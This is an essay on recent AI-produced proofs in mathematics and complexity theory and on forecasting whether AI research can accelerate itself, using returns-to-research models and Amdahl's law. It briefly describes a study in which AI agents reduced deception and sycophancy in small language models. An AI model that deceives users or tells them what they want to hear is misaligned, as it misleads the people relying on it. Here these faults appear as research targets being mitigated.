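Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, read the paper that night. In messages published on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said the paper was so badly written that she needed an AI to follow it, and complained that it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. But she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the few familiar codes specialists had been working with. A code here is a way of spreading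 information out so that a few random checks reveal errors. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists using a code she already had in mind.

So an expert who had every reason to know the existing ideas says the central idea was new. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can only recombine what people have written, unless "recombine" is defined so broadly that it covers most of what mathematicians do.

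The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969. By 1990 it was down to 2.376, and by 2024 to 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually, but in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier described both in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and Lean has checked the exponent.

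Neither an exponential nor an S-curve fitted to the old record would have predicted this drop. The exponent had fallen by about 0.004 in 34 years, then fell by 0.12 at once, after which no further improvement was possible. The practical benefit is unclear, since earlier methods of this kind beat ordinary ones only for matrices far larger than anyone uses. Forecasts of AI therefore can't assume that the new exponent makes training cheaper, even though training consists mostly of matrix multiplication.

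### How much faster the problems fell

Gasarch predicted in 2006 that Unique Games would be proved by 2011, and in 2016 that it would be proved by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another ten to twenty years. His 2016 forecast came true, but when he abandoned it, he evidently wasn't counting on the way the proof would be found.

A fairer test of the rate needs a list of problems fixed in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute made one in 2000, when it offered a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. Seven problems were open for about three years and six for another 23. That is one solution in roughly 160 problem-years, or 0.6 per cent a year, the same rate AI Impacts found for conjectures in general.

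Then in September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions among six problems in three months is less than one in 20,000. Picking this three-month window after seeing the results makes them look more surprising than they are, but not nearly enough to make the old rate plausible.

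Forecasters mostly missed this. After Navier–Stokes, professional-standard forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude had worked on the hypothesis in August and failed to solve it, but had found a lesser result about the same function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. There was no visible progress towards a proof, as one should expect when a discovery has a hazard rate instead of a trend.

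The published successes don't show how often AI fails. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said in August that the company had also tried other major problems and made no progress. To estimate a hazard rate, a forecaster needs to include those attempts in the denominator, but the companies haven't published them.

### How near a proof of P versus NP is

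On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP versus VNP, an algebraic version of P versus NP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Specialists had regarded VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). P versus NP itself was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's report that day on the two proofs.

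The warm-up compares two quantities that one can calculate from a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that half the terms in the determinant have minus signs. This allows shortcuts, so computers can work out a determinant quickly. The new theorem says that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, at least for methods built from addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

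e^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. That eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰ or any other fixed power of n, but it is far below the 2^n or so steps of the best known method.

The same week, Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In 2008 he had used this as his example of a problem nobody knew how to approach. Lance Fortnow, who shares a blog with Gasarch, disagrees. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it, and he stood by an old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

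Aaronson judges mainly by how fast the neighbouring problems are being solved, and Fortnow by the lack of a plan for solving this one. The autumn's results weaken Fortnow's argument, because outsiders saw no plan for the Riemann hypothesis in August either.

But unlike most hard problems, P versus NP comes with proofs that certain methods can't solve it. In the classic case, which Gasarch describes, computers can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers some type of question. Theorists have described one oracle that would make P equal to NP and another that would make them different. Any argument that works equally well whatever oracle is available therefore can't settle the question, which rules out a large family of standard techniques. These barrier results are about as close as anyone has come to demonstrating a conceptual bottleneck, but they rule out only particular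 methods, and neither people nor AI have to use those methods.

### Research without a proof checker

AI is unusually well suited to finding mathematical proofs, because wrong attempts do little harm and a computer can verify a correct one. Williams raises the possibility that this ability doesn't carry over to other tasks, and that AI could keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

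In some experimental research, measurements can substitute fairly well for a proof checker. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers could measure each fault, so the agents could try a remedy, see the score and try again. The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified the faults and decided how to measure them, which is often most of the work in a new field.

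AI does much worse when it has to judge an idea before anyone tries it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would score at least 60 per cent about one time in 25, and this was the best of several models, so the result is weak evidence of any ability. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

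These were among the strongest models in the world on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so judgment of this kind doesn't seem to be improving along with models' other capabilities. But experts' preferences may be a poor guide to which research succeeds. A better test would be to run both projects in each pair and see which one worked, though that would take far longer than asking an expert.

Poor judgment matters less when trials are quick and inexpensive, because an AI can try both proposals. In medicine, trials take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The company took about thirty months to get from choosing a biological target to the first trial in people, which began in early 2022. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all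 goes well. Testing in people would then take about eight years in all. If AI had done the earlier work in an afternoon, the drug would reach patients after eight years instead of ten and a half.

### When better AI speeds up AI research

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine, since experiments take hours or months and usually end with a score. Unlike the other two fields, it can also increase its own supply of researchers. If researchers make AI twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then improve efficiency further. Good's intelligence explosion is the case where nothing slows this loop.

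Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Let r, the returns to research effort, be the number of times that efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, there are twice as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes

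2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. The result is below 1, and progress accelerates, when r is greater than 1. (In the general growth equation, p is 2 − 1/r.) The table supposes that the first doubling takes three months.

| Returns, r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2½ years |
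| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI compared research effort with progress in several kinds of software. They estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for image recognition, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Assuming also that returns would fall as software approached its limits, they estimated about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

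The range is more useful than the central value because it runs from a loop that slows to a stop to one that finishes within a year. All the estimates come from research that people did. They depend on knowing how much effort went into that research, which companies don't publish.

### Rising difficulty

Ramez Naam objected to the loop on these grounds in two essays in 2014. He argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, and that the difficulty might grow with the square or cube of intelligence, or even exponentially. If it grows with the square, doubling intelligence takes four times as much total work. The designers get more done as they get smarter, but only in proportion to their intelligence, so intelligence rises by the same amount each year. This is the first row of the table, where r is 0.5. Growth is still exponential if difficulty rises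 only in proportion to intelligence.

The algebra is right, but there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Estimates of r use efficiency instead because it can be measured. Naam's calculation also leaves out the extra copies a company can run when each one costs less.

His second argument doesn't depend on a scale. A company like Intel has thousands of engineers who use its chips to design the next ones. It is already a self-improving intelligence far beyond any one person, and it has not set off an intelligence explosion.

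David Thorstad makes a related case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He relies on the evidence that research productivity falls as fields advance, and argues that even a modest yearly fall will compound until it outweighs any gain from smarter researchers.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips are among the best evidence for Thorstad's premise, but they don't support his conclusion. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 per cent. Each doubling therefore took only about 17 per cent more research than the last, which makes r about 4.5. Ideas got harder to find, but not nearly hard enough to stop a loop. The loop was never closed, so progress in chips didn't accelerate. Doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of engineers at Intel, which still had to hire them.

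Thorstad's premise is a stronger objection if one uses figures for the whole American economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of productivity there takes roughly eight times as much research as the last, so r is about a third. AI software seems more like chips than like the whole economy, since its researchers improve one product and measure it constantly. But a singularity in Kurzweil's sense would have to include farming, building and medicine, and for those fields the lower value of r may be more accurate.

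### The slowest component

Thorstad's other main argument is that one slow component can hold back a whole process however fast the rest becomes. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl gave a formula for this. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 per cent of the steps, measured by time, 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other ten stay as they were, and the project takes 10.9 days. It is about nine times faster, and 92 per cent of the remaining time goes on the steps that AI didn't touch.

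| Share of the work that speeds up | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times overall | 2 times overall |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Making the fast steps even faster hardly helps. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. This is about what would happen if half the work had become almost instant, though extra staff and computers must explain some of the increase.

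The usual reply is that the slow share isn't fixed, because people reorganise their work around whatever has become easier. If AI uses some of its spare thinking time to choose experiments, and this halves the number needed, the ten slow days become five and the project is 17 times faster instead of nine. The TASTE results weaken this reply, since AI seems to be bad at choosing experiments well.

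In AI research the slow component is probably computing for experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data from four AI companies to try to measure whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing. Extra researchers could do so quite easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models. The loop could run on existing computers if the first result is right, but would be limited by the supply of chips if the second is. Kaplan's view that computing is perhaps the most important resource for AI research fits the second result better, although companies can also learn a lot from small experiments.

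Which component is slow depends on the goal. For anyone who only needed to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, the slow component was finding the proof, since checking it took a day. For a mathematician who wants to understand the primes, it is distilling the proof's ideas, which has only started and which Aaronson expects to take years.

Thorstad's argument works well against a loop that accelerates without limit. If a tenth of the work can't speed up, research can become at most ten times as fast, even when r is well above 1. The argument is much weaker as a reason to expect a long wait, because even a ninefold speed-up would bring the date much closer. Three breakthroughs in sequence that each take ten years on average have an even chance of all arriving within 27 years. If AI makes all of the research nine times faster, that falls to three years, and if only half the work speeds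 up, to about thirteen. A forecaster therefore has to estimate what share of the work will stay slow, and for most goals that estimate will affect the date more than how much AI speeds up the rest.
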